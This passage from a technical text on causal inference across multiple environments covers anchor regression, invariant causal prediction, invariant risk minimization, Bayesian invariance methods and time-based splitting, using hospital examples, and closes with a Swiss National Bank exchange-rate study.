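Suppose acute illness is on average 2 points worse in the second hospital. Mean X and mean Y are both 2 points higher there, so the ratio of the difference in Y to the difference in X is 1. If patients in the second hospital are also one point frailer, X rises by 3 and Y by 4, so the ratio is 1.33. If the hospitals differ only in frailty, or if ambulances sort patients by frailty, the ratio is 2. The bias equals the share of the difference in mean X that comes from frailty (H). Covariance differencing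 has the same weakness, but with variances instead of means.

The hospitals in the table all have the same means, so they are uninformative as instruments. The number of environments also matters more here, because two hospitals provide only one contrast in means, which can determine one coefficient. Instrumental-variable regression with ten predictors needs at least ten contrasts. Causal Dantzig can work with two environments because it uses variances and covariances, which hold more information.

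When data are split by hospital, the hospital label must meet stricter conditions to serve as an instrument than to define environments for ICP. In ICP, the label can affect Y through any recorded predictor. An instrument must also be unrelated to every unrecorded variable, and hospitals usually differ in some unrecorded way.

### Anchor regression

In *Anchor regression*, Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018) use instrumental-variable methods without requiring the strict conditions. Their anchor is a variable, such as an environment label, that may influence X, Y and H directly. *Distributional Anchor Regression* (2021) states that the anchor need only be a source node in the causal graph, meaning that nothing in the system influences it. Under these weaker conditions, the method no longer identifies causal effects. It aims to predict well in environments that differ from the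 training environments in the same ways as those differ from each other, but by more.

For environment labels, let r_i = y_i − x_iᵀb be the error for patient i and r̄_e the average error in environment e, with X and Y centered over the whole dataset. Anchor regression minimizes

$$\frac1n\sum_{e}\sum_{i\in e}(r_i-\bar r_e)^2+\gamma\,\frac1n\sum_e n_e\,\bar r_e^{\,2}.$$

The first term measures how much the errors vary within environments. The second measures how much they vary between environments, which is the part of the error that the environment label can predict. At γ = 1 the sum is the ordinary squared error, so the method is the same as least squares on the pooled data. At γ = 0 the method compares patients only with others in their own environment. As γ grows without limit, the method approaches the instrumental-variable estimate.

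To compute the estimate, the analyst multiplies each environment's mean of every variable by √γ, leaves the deviations from that mean unchanged, and runs least squares on the transformed data. *Distributional robustness of K-class estimators and the PULSE* (2020) adds that, unlike the usual instrumental-variable estimator, this estimator remains well defined when there are fewer instruments than predictors.

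The parameter γ sets the size of the shifts that the method guards against. If the model is linear and the anchor shifts the variables up or down, then for any coefficients b, the objective above, in an unlimited sample, equals the largest expected squared error over a set of shifts. This set contains all shifts along the directions in which the training environments differ, with a mean square up to γ times that seen in training. Minimizing the objective therefore gives the smallest possible worst-case error over the set. Setting γ = 25, for example, covers shifts up to five times as large as those in training, measured by root mean square.

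The next table applies this to two hospitals of equal size. Both have h = v = 1 within the hospital, but mean X is 2 points higher in the second. The rows differ in where those 2 points come from.

| Source of the difference in mean X | γ = 0 | γ = 1 | γ = 25 | γ → ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acute illness | 1.5 | 1.33 | 1.04 | 1 |
| Frailty | 1.5 | 1.67 | 1.96 | 2 |
| Half from each | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

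If acute illness differs, a larger γ moves the coefficient toward the true effect. If frailty differs, a larger γ moves it away, but the predictions are still better. When shifts in frailty are five times as large as in training, the expected squared error is 4.33 with the pooled coefficient, 1.96 with the anchor coefficient, and 27 with the true causal effect of 1. A high X is then mostly a sign of high H, so knowing the effect of severity is of little use to a forecaster. *Deconfounding and Causal Regularization for Stability and External Validity* (2020) makes the same distinction. When the anchor acts on H or Y, the causal coefficients are not identifiable, but the robustness result still holds. This is also why Londschien and colleagues make no causal claims for their intensive-care models.

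Bühlmann describes several ways to choose γ. The analyst can decide in advance how large a shift to prepare for, or hold out whole environments and choose the γ with the smallest worst-case error on them. If all variables are jointly normal and the anchor is a single continuous variable, the analyst can also choose which quantile of the expected squared error across anchor values to minimize. For the 95% quantile, γ is the 95% quantile of a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, about 3.8.

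The guarantee covers only the kinds of change that the label encodes. Rothenhäusler and colleagues therefore advise choosing the anchor to match the robustness one wants, such as location for use in new places or batch for use with new experimental batches. The guarantee is also limited to shifts in means. The hospitals in the first table have equal means, so the penalty is zero and every γ gives the pooled slope. If ambulances choose hospitals according to patients' frailty, the hospital is not a source node, so the theorem's assumption fails.

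### Time and place as stand-ins for hidden contexts

Some confounders do not vary within an environment. Staffing may be constant within a hospital over the period of study, and the weather on a given day may be the same for a whole city. The remedy is then to compare observations within environments, whereas an instrument uses the differences between them. Suppose H is a property of the hospital, +1 in one and −1 in the other, and V has variance 1 in each. Comparing patients within hospitals gives a slope of 1, the true effect, because H is the same for all patients in a hospital. Pooled training gives 1.5, and the instrumental ratio gives 2. In anchor regression, γ = 0 gives the true effect here, and larger values give more bias.

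The same label can therefore require opposite analyses. If the confounder is constant within each environment, the analyst should rely on variation within environments. If it varies from patient to patient with the same distribution in every environment, it confounds comparisons within environments, and only the differences between environments are informative. Hospitals often have both kinds of confounder, and then both comparisons are confounded.

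*Causal Discovery for Time Series from Multiple Datasets with Latent Contexts* (Günther, Ninad and Runge, 2023) applies the within-environment idea to discovering causal graphs from several time series. Its motivating example is river runoff in several catchments. Large-scale weather changes over time but affects all the catchments, whereas altitude differs between catchments but does not change. Either may be unrecorded. The paper's algorithm, J-PCMCI+, pools the datasets and adds an indicator for the time point and another for the dataset. Conditioning on these indicators prevents any context that depends only on time or only on place from creating a spurious link between the measured variables.

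ICP discards any set of predictors that leaves the environment label informative about Y, whereas J-PCMCI+ conditions on the label because it may carry such information. Separate indicators for hospital and day do not help with a confounder that varies in both time and place, such as a local outbreak, or with one that varies between patients. An indicator for every combination of hospital and day would account for the outbreak, but it would leave few patients to compare within each combination.

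Recorded variables can also serve as proxies for a hidden confounder. *Invariant Feature Extraction Through Conditional Independence and the Optimal Transport Barycenter Problem* (Bounos, Groisman and colleagues, 2025) considers diagnosis, where the predictors are symptoms and therefore effects of the disease Y. A confounder Z, such as a feature of the patient's medical history, also affects the symptoms, and its correlation with Y differs between environments. In the paper's toy example, X1 = Z + noise and X2 = Y − Z + noise. X1 predicts Y only as long as Z and Y are correlated. Adding X1 and X2 cancels Z and leaves Y plus noise, so the sum depends on Z only through Y and has the same relation to the disease in every environment.

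Their method searches for such combinations by penalizing any dependence on Z among patients with the same Y. If Z is unknown, contextual variables such as demographics can replace it during training. Bounos and colleagues prove that, when the variables are jointly normal, this substitution loses nothing if the covariance matrix between the confounders and their stand-ins has full rank. Roughly, each confounder must be correlated with the stand-ins in its own way. The analyst cannot check this directly because the confounders are unobserved. The stand-ins must also have no direct effect on the symptoms, an assumption that may be hard to defend for a variable such as age.

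### Detecting hidden confounding

Data from several environments can sometimes reveal whether a hidden confounder is present, which a single dataset generally cannot. In *Detecting Hidden Confounding in Observational Data Using Multiple Environments*, Karlsson and Krijthe (2023) assume that the mechanisms behind different variables change independently of each other. If the environments are hospitals and there is no hidden confounder, the way X arises in a hospital carries no information about how Y depends on X there. A hidden confounder is part of both mechanisms and makes them appear linked.

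The running example has this pattern, with the slope falling as the variance of X rises. In three hospitals with h = 1 and v equal to 1, 2 and 3, the variance of X is 2, 3 and 4, and the slope is 1.5, 1.33 and 1.25. Without confounding, the slope would be 1 in all three.

Karlsson and Krijthe turn the idea into a test of conditional independence. The test usually gave the right answer in simulations and partly simulated real data, especially when the confounding was strong. An analyst who compares slopes and variances needs many environments, because each one contributes only one pair of numbers. Slopes and variances might also be related for reasons other than confounding. If the true relation between X and Y is curved, the slope of a fitted line depends on the spread of X. If hospitals with more varied patients also treat them differently, the mechanisms do not change independently.

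A simpler check is to compare two estimates that would agree if there were no confounding. For the first row of the first table, pooled training gives 1.33 and covariance differencing gives 1, which suggests confounding. Rothenhäusler and colleagues similarly propose that if anchor regression gives the same answer as least squares, the relation is unconfounded and its coefficients are causal. Agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement, however, because this inference needs an assumption that excludes cancellation. When frailty and acute illness contribute equally to the difference in mean X, every γ gives 1.5. Covariance differencing and pooled training also agree on 1.5 when both variances double.

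### Treatment effects when one of two invariances fails

To estimate the effect of a treatment T from observational records, an analyst has to adjust for the right covariates. Adjusting for all of them can introduce bias, because some may be consequences of the treatment. In *Doubly robust identification of treatment effects from multiple environments*, De Bartolomeis, Kostin and colleagues (2025) use several environments to find a suitable set of covariates without knowing the causal graph.

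The RAMEN algorithm requires that the records contain all direct causes of either the treatment T or the outcome Y, and that the average of that variable given its direct causes is the same in every environment. It scores each set of covariates by how far it departs from this invariance, once for T and once for Y, and chooses the set with the lowest single score. It then adjusts for that set, using models of both the outcome and the treatment.

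Suppose doctors in all hospitals prescribe a drug according to the same recorded severity score, but recovery also depends on support at home, which is unrecorded and differs between regions. The relation between the records and recovery then varies between regions, but the prescribing rule is invariant, and adjusting for the severity score is enough to remove confounding. If hospitals instead prescribe according to unrecorded habits that affect recovery only through the treatment, the prescribing rule varies between hospitals, while the distribution of recovery given the treatment and the recorded causes stays the same.

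The method fails if neither invariance holds. If unrecorded frailty influences both the prescription and the recovery, as H influences X and Y in the running example, the records omit a cause of both. RAMEN would still select the set with the smallest departure from invariance, and if the departures were small, the analyst might trust the estimate.

It also requires the environments to differ enough that every invariant set predicts T or Y exactly as its true causes do. De Bartolomeis and colleagues note that two environments can be enough if the noise in all variables changes at once, but if each environment changes only one variable, the number needed grows with the number of variables. Patients of every kind must have some chance of receiving the treatment and some chance of not receiving it. No recorded variable may lie on the path from treatment to outcome. A study of vasopressors would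 violate this last condition if its records included blood pressure after treatment, because vasopressors are meant to help by raising blood pressure.

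## How many environments, how large and how different

An analyst with a fixed number of records can form many small environments or a few large ones. With unlimited data, the finer split would never be worse, because extra environments that do not act on Y can only add variables to the set that ICP reports.

Splitting a limited dataset into more environments leaves fewer records in each and adds comparisons. ICP's residual test divides the error level α among two comparisons per environment, so at α = 0.05 each comparison needs a p-value of 0.0125 or lower to be significant with two environments, 0.00125 with twenty and about 0.0001 with 240.

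### Environments as mixtures

Peters and colleagues describe each observed environment as a mixture of underlying settings. If setting j has distribution F_j and makes up a share w_j^e of environment e, then

$$F_e=\sum_j w_j^e\,F_j .$$

Pooling two environments of equal size averages their weights. If Y depends on its direct causes in the same way in every environment, it also does so in every mixture of them, so the set of true causes stays invariant after pooling and ICP's guarantee still holds. But pooling can hide the differences that ICP needs to reject false sets.

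Hospitals A and B from the three-variable example show how quickly this happens. They differ only in how much severity at admission varies, which changes the slope of Y on the instrument reading X2. Suppose the records no longer name the hospital, and the analyst splits them into two blocks that each contain patients from both hospitals. The last column gives the approximate block size needed for an 80% chance of detecting the difference in slopes at the 5% level.

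| B's share of the patients in each block | Slope of Y on X2 in each block | Patients needed per block |
|---|---|---|
| 0% and 100% | 0.67 and 0.80 | 170 |
| 20% and 80% | 0.71 and 0.78 | 530 |
| 40% and 60% | 0.74 and 0.76 | 5,000 |
| 50% and 50% | 0.75 and 0.75 | no number is enough |

In the last row, the blocks have identical distributions even though the hospitals differ as much as before, so ICP identifies no causal predictors, just as with two random halves. Splitting by calendar year likewise removes seasonal differences between environments, since every year contains one winter and one summer.

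Some pooling does little harm. Hospital C has the same mix of patients as A but poorer equipment. If the analyst merges A and C and compares them with B, {X1} is still the only set that passes, but the evidence against {X1, X2} is weaker. The best weights for {X1, X2} are 2/3 and 1/3 in the merged group, which is closer to B's 1/2 and 1/2 than C's own 3/4 and 1/4.

### Trying several partitions

An analyst who does not know the right grouping may want to try several. Each partition has a chance of up to α of rejecting the true set of causes, and ICP can then name a variable that is not a cause. With ten partitions at the 5% level, the chance of at least one such rejection can reach about 40% if the errors are independent and 50% if they are not. Reporting only the partition with the most findings makes the problem worse, because wrongly rejecting the true set can add findings.

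Peters and colleagues recommend either settling the trade-off in advance or trying several poolings and adjusting α for the number tried. The simplest adjustment for m partitions is to test each at level α/m and discard a set of predictors if any partition rejects it. The set of true causes then passes all m tests with probability at least 1 − α, which is enough to prove ICP's guarantee. The analyst has to count every partition tried, including those that gave uninteresting results.

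### How many environments ICP and IRM need

For linear Gaussian models, Peters and colleagues prove that ICP can identify all the direct causes if the data include an undisturbed environment and, for each predictor, one experiment that fixes it at a value other than its usual mean. With 20 predictors, that makes 21 environments. But two environments are enough for any number of predictors if the second rescales the noise in every predictor by independent random factors. These conditions are sufficient, but fewer changes may be enough.

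IRM can need many more environments. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) studies a classifier whose inputs mix two kinds of features. Invariant features have a fixed relation to the label, while the d_e environmental features, such as an image's background, have a relation to the label that varies between environments. If the inputs are a linear function of these features and data are unlimited, IRM finds the best invariant predictor only when there are more than d_e environments.

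Two environments may not be enough, because IRM can combine unstable features into a stable one. Suppose that in one country the background is 2 units greener and 1 unit brighter for cows than for camels, and in another it is 1 unit greener and 2 units brighter. Neither feature has a stable relation to the animal, but their sum is 3 units higher for cows in both countries. If the noise is also the same, one classifier based on the sum is optimal in both, so IRM allows it. IRM's objective also favors including the sum, because it adds information to the animal's shape. A third country where both differences are 1 unit rules out the sum and every other weighted combination of the two features.

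ICP does not have this problem because it chooses from a finite list of subsets and has no weights that could be tuned until the differences between environments cancel. Two environments can therefore be enough for ICP with many measured variables, but not for IRM with many background features.

Arjovsky and colleagues had given a higher count, d − r + d/r environments, where d is the number of input dimensions and r is the number of dimensions in the representation. With 100 input dimensions, of which 10 are invariant, their formula gives 100 environments, compared with 91 for Rosenfeld and colleagues, and few real datasets have that many.

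For nonlinear models, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that ignores environmental features on inputs close to the training data and uses them on all other inputs. Its IRM penalty is tiny, but in a sufficiently different environment it makes almost the same predictions as a model trained on the pooled data. If the relation between the environmental features and the label reverses there, nearly all its predictions are wrong. Training environments that covered the whole range of possibilities would prevent this, but pooled training should then do about as well as IRM. The proof does not show that training would find such a predictor.

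### How many records

Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, calculate how much data IRM needs to come close to the best invariant predictor. For a finite list H of linear models and enough suitably different environments, the squared distance between the two coefficient vectors is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ if the total number of records exceeds

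$$\frac{16L'^4}{\epsilon^2}\,\log\frac{2|H|}{\delta},$$

where L′ is a bound on the gradient of the loss. Halving the distance therefore takes 16 times as many records, while doubling the number of candidate models adds only a constant.

Under covariate shift, pooled training reaches the same predictor as IRM with a similar number of records, so there is little reason to use IRM. If the inputs include an effect of Y or a variable that shares a hidden confounder with Y, pooled training stays biased however many records it has. The number of environments IRM needs grows with the complexity of the model. For a polynomial of degree p in k features, Ahuja and colleagues require on the order of k^p environments, or roughly 100 for a quadratic in ten features and 1,000 for a cubic.

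They tested these predictions on handwritten digits whose color predicted the label well in two training environments but was misleading in a third. With 1,000 to 60,000 images, pooled training did poorly at every sample size when color was an effect of the label, when it shared a confounder with the label, and when both were true. IRM did better in all three cases, though with confounding alone its error rate was still 0.45, compared with 0.7 for pooled training and 0.5 for guessing. In a fourth version with only covariate shift, neither method was clearly better.

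### What has to differ

When Patel's two activation conditions hold, the direct causes of Y form the unique smallest invariant set. Any larger invariant set contains these causes plus variables that carry no information about Y once the causes are known.

The distribution of the causes must change between environments to rule out sets that omit a cause. Suppose Y = X1 + Z + noise, where Z is the patient's age and is independent of X1. If age has the same distribution in every hospital, leaving it out adds the same amount of noise everywhere. {X1} then passes the test, and nothing in the data shows that a cause is missing. If one hospital's patients are older, the intercept of the regression on X1 differs there and {X1} fails.

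Each direct cause therefore needs an environment in which its distribution given the other causes changes, and that change has to affect Y. It may not if the cause's effect levels off, for example if age makes no further difference in the most severe cases.

Patel simulated 1,000 candidate variables, four true causes and five environments, and measured the overlap between the reported and true causes on a scale from 0 to 1. Intersecting all the accepted sets, as ICP does, gave an overlap of 0.41 when the causes changed clearly between environments, 0.15 when they changed weakly and 0.03 when the condition failed. In the last case, the method usually reported few or no variables, so its errors were mostly missed causes.

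Larger samples also reduced the number of sets the test accepted. At a sample size of 500, it accepted on average 25 of the 210 four-variable sets it examined, and the accepted sets had no variable in common. At 2,000, it accepted four.

Patel's recovery guarantee depends on the size of the smallest environment, because the method must estimate the distribution of Y in each one. It also requires every false set's departure from invariance, summed over the E environments, to exceed 4E(1 + √E)² times the squared estimation error. Going from two environments to twenty raises this multiplier about 51-fold, but raises the sum only about tenfold if every environment contributes equally. The estimation error also grows as the environments shrink. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so it may overstate the harm of a fine split.

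Very large differences between environments are also a problem because they leave little overlap in X. Patel found that tests which must predict the environment from X are especially unreliable when the environments differ strongly.

### Bayesian methods for few or small environments

ICP's output does not distinguish a variable that the data rule out from one that they leave undecided. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data*, instead give every set S a probability:

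$$p(S\mid\text{data})\ \propto\ p(S)\prod_{e}\prod_{i\in e}\frac{g(y_i\mid x_{i,S})}{p_e(y_i\mid x_{i,S})}.$$

Here p(S) is the prior probability of the set, p_e is the distribution of Y given S fitted to environment e alone, and g is the distribution fitted to all environments together. If S is invariant, the two fits nearly agree and the ratios stay close to 1. Otherwise the pooled fit is worse and the probability of S falls.

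When hospitals A and C are compared, the empty set and {X1} both pass, so ICP selects no variables. With equal prior probabilities and plenty of data, this method would divide the probability between those two sets. X1 would get roughly one half and X2 near zero, so the analyst would learn that X1 is undecided and X2 is not a candidate.

Wu and colleagues also show how fast the probability concentrates on the true set when only one set is invariant. With n records in each of E environments, the probability of all other sets shrinks roughly like

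$$e^{-\kappa\,nE\,\mu_{\min}},$$

where κ is a constant between 0 and 1, and μ_min measures how much the environments differ for the false set that is hardest to detect. Since nE is the total number of records, cutting the same records more finely speeds up learning only if it increases μ_min. The cut must also leave enough records to fit each p_e.

They recommend merging similar conditions when environments are too small, and limiting the number of predictors in a set. In an updated version of the yeast data, each gene deletion has only one sample, so they kept all the deletions in one environment. A fast approximation of their method made 371 correct predictions, compared with 67 for ICP after a preliminary selection of ten genes. The approximation also had a higher share of correct predictions among those that could be tested.

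The Bayesian method finds more causes than ICP but lacks ICP's limit on false ones. In simulations with ten predictors and few environments, ICP usually returned an empty set, while the Bayesian method more often found the exact set but also more often included false predictors. With 20 environments, both were nearly always right. The Bayesian method also ignores uncertainty in the fitted distributions, which is greatest when environments are small.

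*Bayesian Hierarchical Invariant Prediction* (Madaleno, Sand and colleagues, 2025) fits one regression with separate coefficients for each environment and assumes that each predictor's coefficients vary around a common mean. Estimates for small environments can then also use data from the others. The method selects predictors whose coefficients are clearly nonzero and have a pooling factor close to 1. The pooling factor compares how much the estimated coefficients differ between environments with how much they could differ given the remaining uncertainty.

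One simulation modelled how long buses wait at stops, with each stop as an environment. The true causes of the waiting time were the number of passengers getting on and the number getting off. With 100 records per stop, the Bayesian method and invariant causal prediction (ICP) both found only the number getting on. With 500 records per stop, the Bayesian method found both causes, but ICP still missed the number getting off.

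When environments are small, a pooling factor near 1 is weak evidence that a coefficient is the same in all of them, because with few records the model pulls the coefficients toward their common mean whether or not they are equal. Using all predictors in one regression also avoids ICP's search through subsets, but it can lead the method to accept or reject the wrong predictors. In hospitals A and B, X1 and X2 each have a weight of 1/2, so with enough data the method would accept X2 even though it is an effect of Y. Once the analyst adds hospital C, both weights vary and the method would reject both predictors. ICP reports {X1} with or without hospital C.

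### Two decades, twenty years or 240 months

Suppose an analyst has 20 years of data with ten independent records a month, or 2,400 in all, and a false set of predictors leaves residuals whose mean changes. The table shows the approximate chance that the residual test's comparison of means detects the change, depending on how long it lasts and how large it is in standard deviations (SD) of the residuals.

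| Change in the mean residual | Two decades | Twenty years | 240 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 SD throughout the second decade | 99% | 30% | 5% |
| 0.5 SD for one calendar year | 10% | 98% | 12% |
| 2 SD for one month | 2% | 10% | 99% |

Decade-long blocks average out short disturbances, and month-long blocks contain too few records to reveal small, lasting ones. Block length should therefore match how long the conditions that change X usually last. If the analyst does not know this, trying all three partitions, each at a third of the error level, reduces the chance of detection only slightly, because the chances on the diagonal of the table stay at 96% or higher. Choosing the wrong single partition can lower the chance to 2%.

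The number of records limits how finely the data can be split. Many economic series have one record a month, so 20 years of data contain 240 records. Splitting them by month leaves one record in each environment, which is too few to fit any regression. Splitting by year gives 12 records per environment, enough for a regression on two or three predictors, and splitting by decade gives 120.

The number of blocks also overstates the variety in the data. If the 240 months are mixtures of five economic settings, any false relation that is the same in all five is the same in every month. For linear IRM, those months count as at most five environments, which can rule out at most four environmental features. Merging months from the same setting, even years apart, gives larger samples and keeps the contrasts between settings, but merging neighboring months from different settings weakens those contrasts.

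## Splitting by time period

Most records carry a date, and a date nearly always satisfies the rule that Y must not influence the environment label. A patient's condition in hospital, for example, cannot change the day the patient arrived. The analyst still has to pick the right date. If Y is the length of stay and the split uses the year of discharge, a patient who arrives in late December falls in the old year only if the stay is short, so Y influences the label. Splitting by the date of admission avoids this problem.

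Splitting by time is more likely to violate the other requirement, that the environment must not act on Y. Treatments, staffing levels and diagnostic criteria change over time, and any of these changes may alter the outcome for patients whose recorded predictors are the same. As with the better nursing at hospital D, ICP's output is then empty or, if the change is too small to detect reliably, possibly wrong.

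Unmeasured trends are a common form of this problem. Suppose a hospital's funding T rises steadily from 0 to 10 over 20 years. Funding increases both the amount of testing, X = T + noise, and patients' recovery, Y = T + noise. The two noise terms are independent and have variance 1. Testing has no effect on recovery, and nobody recorded the funding.

| Block length | Slope of Y on X in every block | Intercept in the first and last block |
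|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 0.89 | 0.5 (one block) |
| 10 years | 0.68 | 0.8 and 2.4 |
| 5 years | 0.34 | 0.8 and 5.8 |
| 1 year | 0.02 | 0.2 and 9.6 |

For any block length, the slope is the same in every block, so a method that compared only slopes would classify the relation as invariant. But the intercepts differ, and with enough data ICP's residual test rejects {X}. It also rejects the empty set, so ICP's output is empty. Shorter blocks also shrink the false slope, because funding barely changes within a year.

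Neighboring observations are also often correlated. If the residuals of the correct model have a correlation of 0.5 from one month to the next, and the correlation fades geometrically after that, the average of a long block has about three times the variance it would have if the months were independent. A test that ignores this and aims for a 5% error rate will reject the true causes about 26% of the time. Dependence among the predictors alone doesn't cause this problem, because invariance concerns only Y given X. Wu, Teng and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Time Series*, explain that theory for time series usually replaces independence with "mixing", the assumption that dependence fades as the gap between observations grows. Abrupt changes need a separate term in the resulting error bounds.

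### Calendar blocks, known events and estimated change points

Fixed calendar blocks keep ICP's guarantee intact because the analyst can choose them before looking at the data. They lose power when their boundaries miss the dates at which conditions changed. For example, suppose the mean residual of a false set of predictors rises by 0.4 standard deviations after month 90 of a 240-month record. A test at the 5% level that compares the months before and after the change detects it about 85% of the time. Comparing the first decade with the second reduces this to about 64%, because the first decade includes 30 months from after the change.

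A known event gives a better boundary, provided the analyst also knows what it changed. If hospital A switches to poorer instruments in 2012 and resembles hospital C from then on, a cut at 2012 shows that the relation between Y and the reading X2 is unstable. If hospital A improves its nursing in 2015 and comes to resemble hospital D, every set fails with a cut at 2015. A new record system, like the one the Boston hospital introduced in 2008, is harder to classify. The patients may be no different, but if staff now code the outcome differently, the event acts on Y as recorded.

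If no known event supplies the dates at which to split the data, the analyst can try to estimate them. *Causal Change Point Detection and Localization* (Huang, Peters and Pfister, 2024) defines a regression change point as a date when the linear regression of Y on all the predictors changes, either in its coefficients or in the distribution of its residuals. At a causal change point, the regression changes for every possible set of predictors, so no set is invariant. The better nursing produces a causal change point. The poorer instruments at hospital A produce only a regression change point, because the regression of Y on X1 is the same before and after.

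The test indicates a causal change only if it rejects the invariance of every set of predictors. It needs no correction for the number of sets, because if one set is invariant, a false alarm requires rejecting that particular set. An analyst who finds the date of a causal change could run ICP separately on the data before and after it, instead of using the two periods as environments.

Hidden confounding can cause a false positive in the test. One of Huang and colleagues' examples has the same form as the earlier frailty example, with an unrecorded H that raises both X and Y. At some date H stops influencing X. The slope of Y on X then falls from 1.67 to 1, and the variance of Y falls from 10 to 4, so neither {X} nor the empty set is invariant. But one extra point of X raises Y by one point both before and after that date, and the noise in Y stays the same.

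Pfister, Bühlmann and Peters (2018), in *Invariant Causal Prediction for Sequential Data*, argue against estimating change points with a standard method and passing the resulting blocks to ICP. If the search uses the predictors, one of them may be an effect of Y, and the blocks then depend on Y's noise. The paper illustrates the danger with clustering. Suppose Y has no causes, and X is the sign of Y plus noise. If both noise terms have variance 1 and the analyst splits the records by the sign of X, the mean of Y is about 0.54 in one group and −0.54 in the other. ICP then rejects the empty set, even though it is the correct answer. A change-point search has less freedom than clustering because it has to keep neighboring records together, but it can go wrong in the same way.

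Searching only for changes in Y loses power instead. In another of their examples, with 400 observations, X1 and X2 both cause Y. Both shift after observation 100, but the distribution of Y stays the same until X2 later shifts alone, so a search on Y can find only the later date. Comparing the two resulting blocks fails to reject {X1} (p = 0.554), even though the set omits X2. A test over a finer grid of dates rejects it (p = 0.039). Estimating every change is also wasteful when a record has many changes but only a few affect invariance, because it leaves ICP with many small blocks.

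### Sequential invariant causal prediction

The method that Pfister and colleagues propose, sequential ICP, does not decide where the changes are. It compares many overlapping blocks and treats all the comparisons together as one test. The underlying model lets Y depend on its direct causes in the same period and on the last p values of every variable:

$$Y_t=\sum_{j\in S^*} b_j X_{j,t}+\sum_{k=1}^{p}\Big(c_k Y_{t-k}+\sum_{j} d_{jk} X_{j,t-k}\Big)+\varepsilon_t .$$

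The noise ε is normal, independent from period to period and constant in variance, and the coefficients b, c and d stay the same throughout. The predictors may change in any way and at any time. The procedure has six steps:

1. For a candidate set S, regress Y on the current values of the predictors in S and on the last p values of Y and of all predictors.
2. Divide the list of residuals by its overall length (the square root of the sum of squares).
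3. Lay a grid of dates over the record, form every block that runs from one grid date to another, and measure how much the residuals differ between blocks. Combine the differences into one number by taking their maximum or their sum.
4. Generate artificial normal noise many times, regress it on the same variables, scale its residuals and compute the same number.
5. Reject S at the 5% level if the real number is larger than 95% of the artificial ones.
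6. Repeat for every set S and intersect the accepted sets, as in ordinary ICP.

The artificial noise is a fair comparison because of the scaling. Write P for the matrix that turns Y into its fitted values. If S is invariant, then

$$\tilde R=\frac{(I-P)\,Y}{\lVert (I-P)\,Y\rVert}=\frac{(I-P)\,\varepsilon}{\lVert (I-P)\,\varepsilon\rVert}.$$

The regression removes the unknown coefficients, and the division cancels the unknown noise variance. The result depends only on the observed regressors and on standard normal noise, which can be simulated.

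A grid with ten interior dates gives 66 blocks, including the whole record. The usual correction for so many comparisons would make each one very strict. Here the cut-off comes from artificial data put through the same comparisons, so it already accounts for their number and for the overlap between blocks.

The measure of difference used in step 3 affects only the test's power. Comparing the means and variances of the residuals is fast but can miss a change. Suppose Y = X + noise for 100 periods and Y = −X + noise for the next 100, while X keeps the same distribution. The pooled slope is about zero, and the residuals look alike in both halves. Regressing the residuals on X within each half detects the change, because the slopes are 1 and −1.

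A "combined" test, modeled on the Chow test from econometrics, checks the coefficients and the residual variance at once, but it responds to the square of a difference in coefficients. To detect a difference half as large, it therefore needs about 16 times as many observations. The paper favors a "decoupled" test, which checks the two separately, each at half the error level, and needs about four times as many observations.

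The analyst must also choose the number of lags p. Too few lags leave dependence in the residuals, and too many leave too little data for estimation. Choosing the p that gives the most findings would undermine the error guarantee. It is safer to run the method for several values of p at a correspondingly stricter significance level and report every variable found. Wu and colleagues note that the lags may also shift when conditions change. If a policy that used to take three months to have an effect now takes one, the coefficients on past values are no longer constant and the model fails for every set of predictors.

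In simulations with 100 to 500 observations and two changes at random dates, a ten-point grid found the true causes almost as often as a grid placed on the actual change dates. Cutting a long, uniform block into pieces sometimes helped when the test summed the differences, because the sum then gave more weight to comparisons with the short blocks. This benefit disappears when the pieces are too small.

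A large shock to X in a single period of a 200-period series can be enough for the method to reject false sets of predictors, because the shock spreads to the other variables. When the simulations instead put an extreme value into Y itself, every set was rejected and the output was usually empty.

### The Swiss National Bank study

Pfister and colleagues applied sequential ICP to the exchange rate between the euro and the Swiss franc, using monthly data from January 1999 to January 2017. The outcome is the rate's monthly log return, which is roughly its percentage change. They wanted to know which variables affect the rate within the same month. Monthly data don't show the order of events within a month, so timing can't identify these causes.

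Six of the nine predictors describe the Swiss National Bank's policy. One is the change in the call money rate, a short-term interest rate. The other five are monthly changes in the shares of the bank's assets held as foreign-currency investments, reserve positions at the International Monetary Fund, monetary assistance loans, franc securities and other assets. The last three are growth in Swiss gross domestic product (GDP), growth in euro-area GDP and Swiss inflation. The analysis assumes that the bank cannot set the exchange rate directly and can influence it only through these variables.

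Once the regression included past values of all the variables, the mean exchange-rate return and the regression coefficients were fairly stable over the 18 years. Tests for changes in either could not reject the empty set. Only the residual variance was unstable, so the analysis used five tests that can detect changes in variance.

Leaving out a cause can make the residual variance differ between periods. If a predictor with coefficient 1 has variance 1 in quiet years and 4 in active years, and the other noise has variance 1, the residual variances are 2 and 5 without the predictor and 1 in both periods with it.

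With four lags, three of the five tests found the share of foreign-currency investments and Swiss GDP significant at the 5% level. These were the block-wise variance test, the decoupled test and a test that fits a smooth curve to the squared residuals over time. The other two, the combined test and a general test of independence between residuals and time, lacked the power to find either variable. The same two predictors had the lowest p-values across most tests and lags. The p-values rose with the number of lags, as expected with about 217 months of data, because four lags of ten variables already require 40 coefficients in addition to those for the current predictors.

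The findings are economically plausible, since buying foreign currency is a known way for the bank to weaken the franc. They are also fragile. The study examined several tests and lag lengths, and the 5% significance level at four lags is not adjusted for that choice. Both variables may also partly be effects of the exchange rate. The study converts Swiss GDP to euros at the month's average exchange rate, so a stronger franc can raise measured GDP even if Swiss output stays the same. When the euro gains against the franc, the bank's euro holdings are worth more francs and can make up a larger share of its assets.

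The assumption that nothing acts on Y directly is also doubtful. From September 2011 to January 2015 the bank enforced a minimum rate of 1.20 francs per euro, which limited how far the exchange rate could move, regardless of the other predictors. Pfister and colleagues present the study only as an illustration and suggest that more specific economic indicators might work better than GDP.

### Four periods at one Boston hospital

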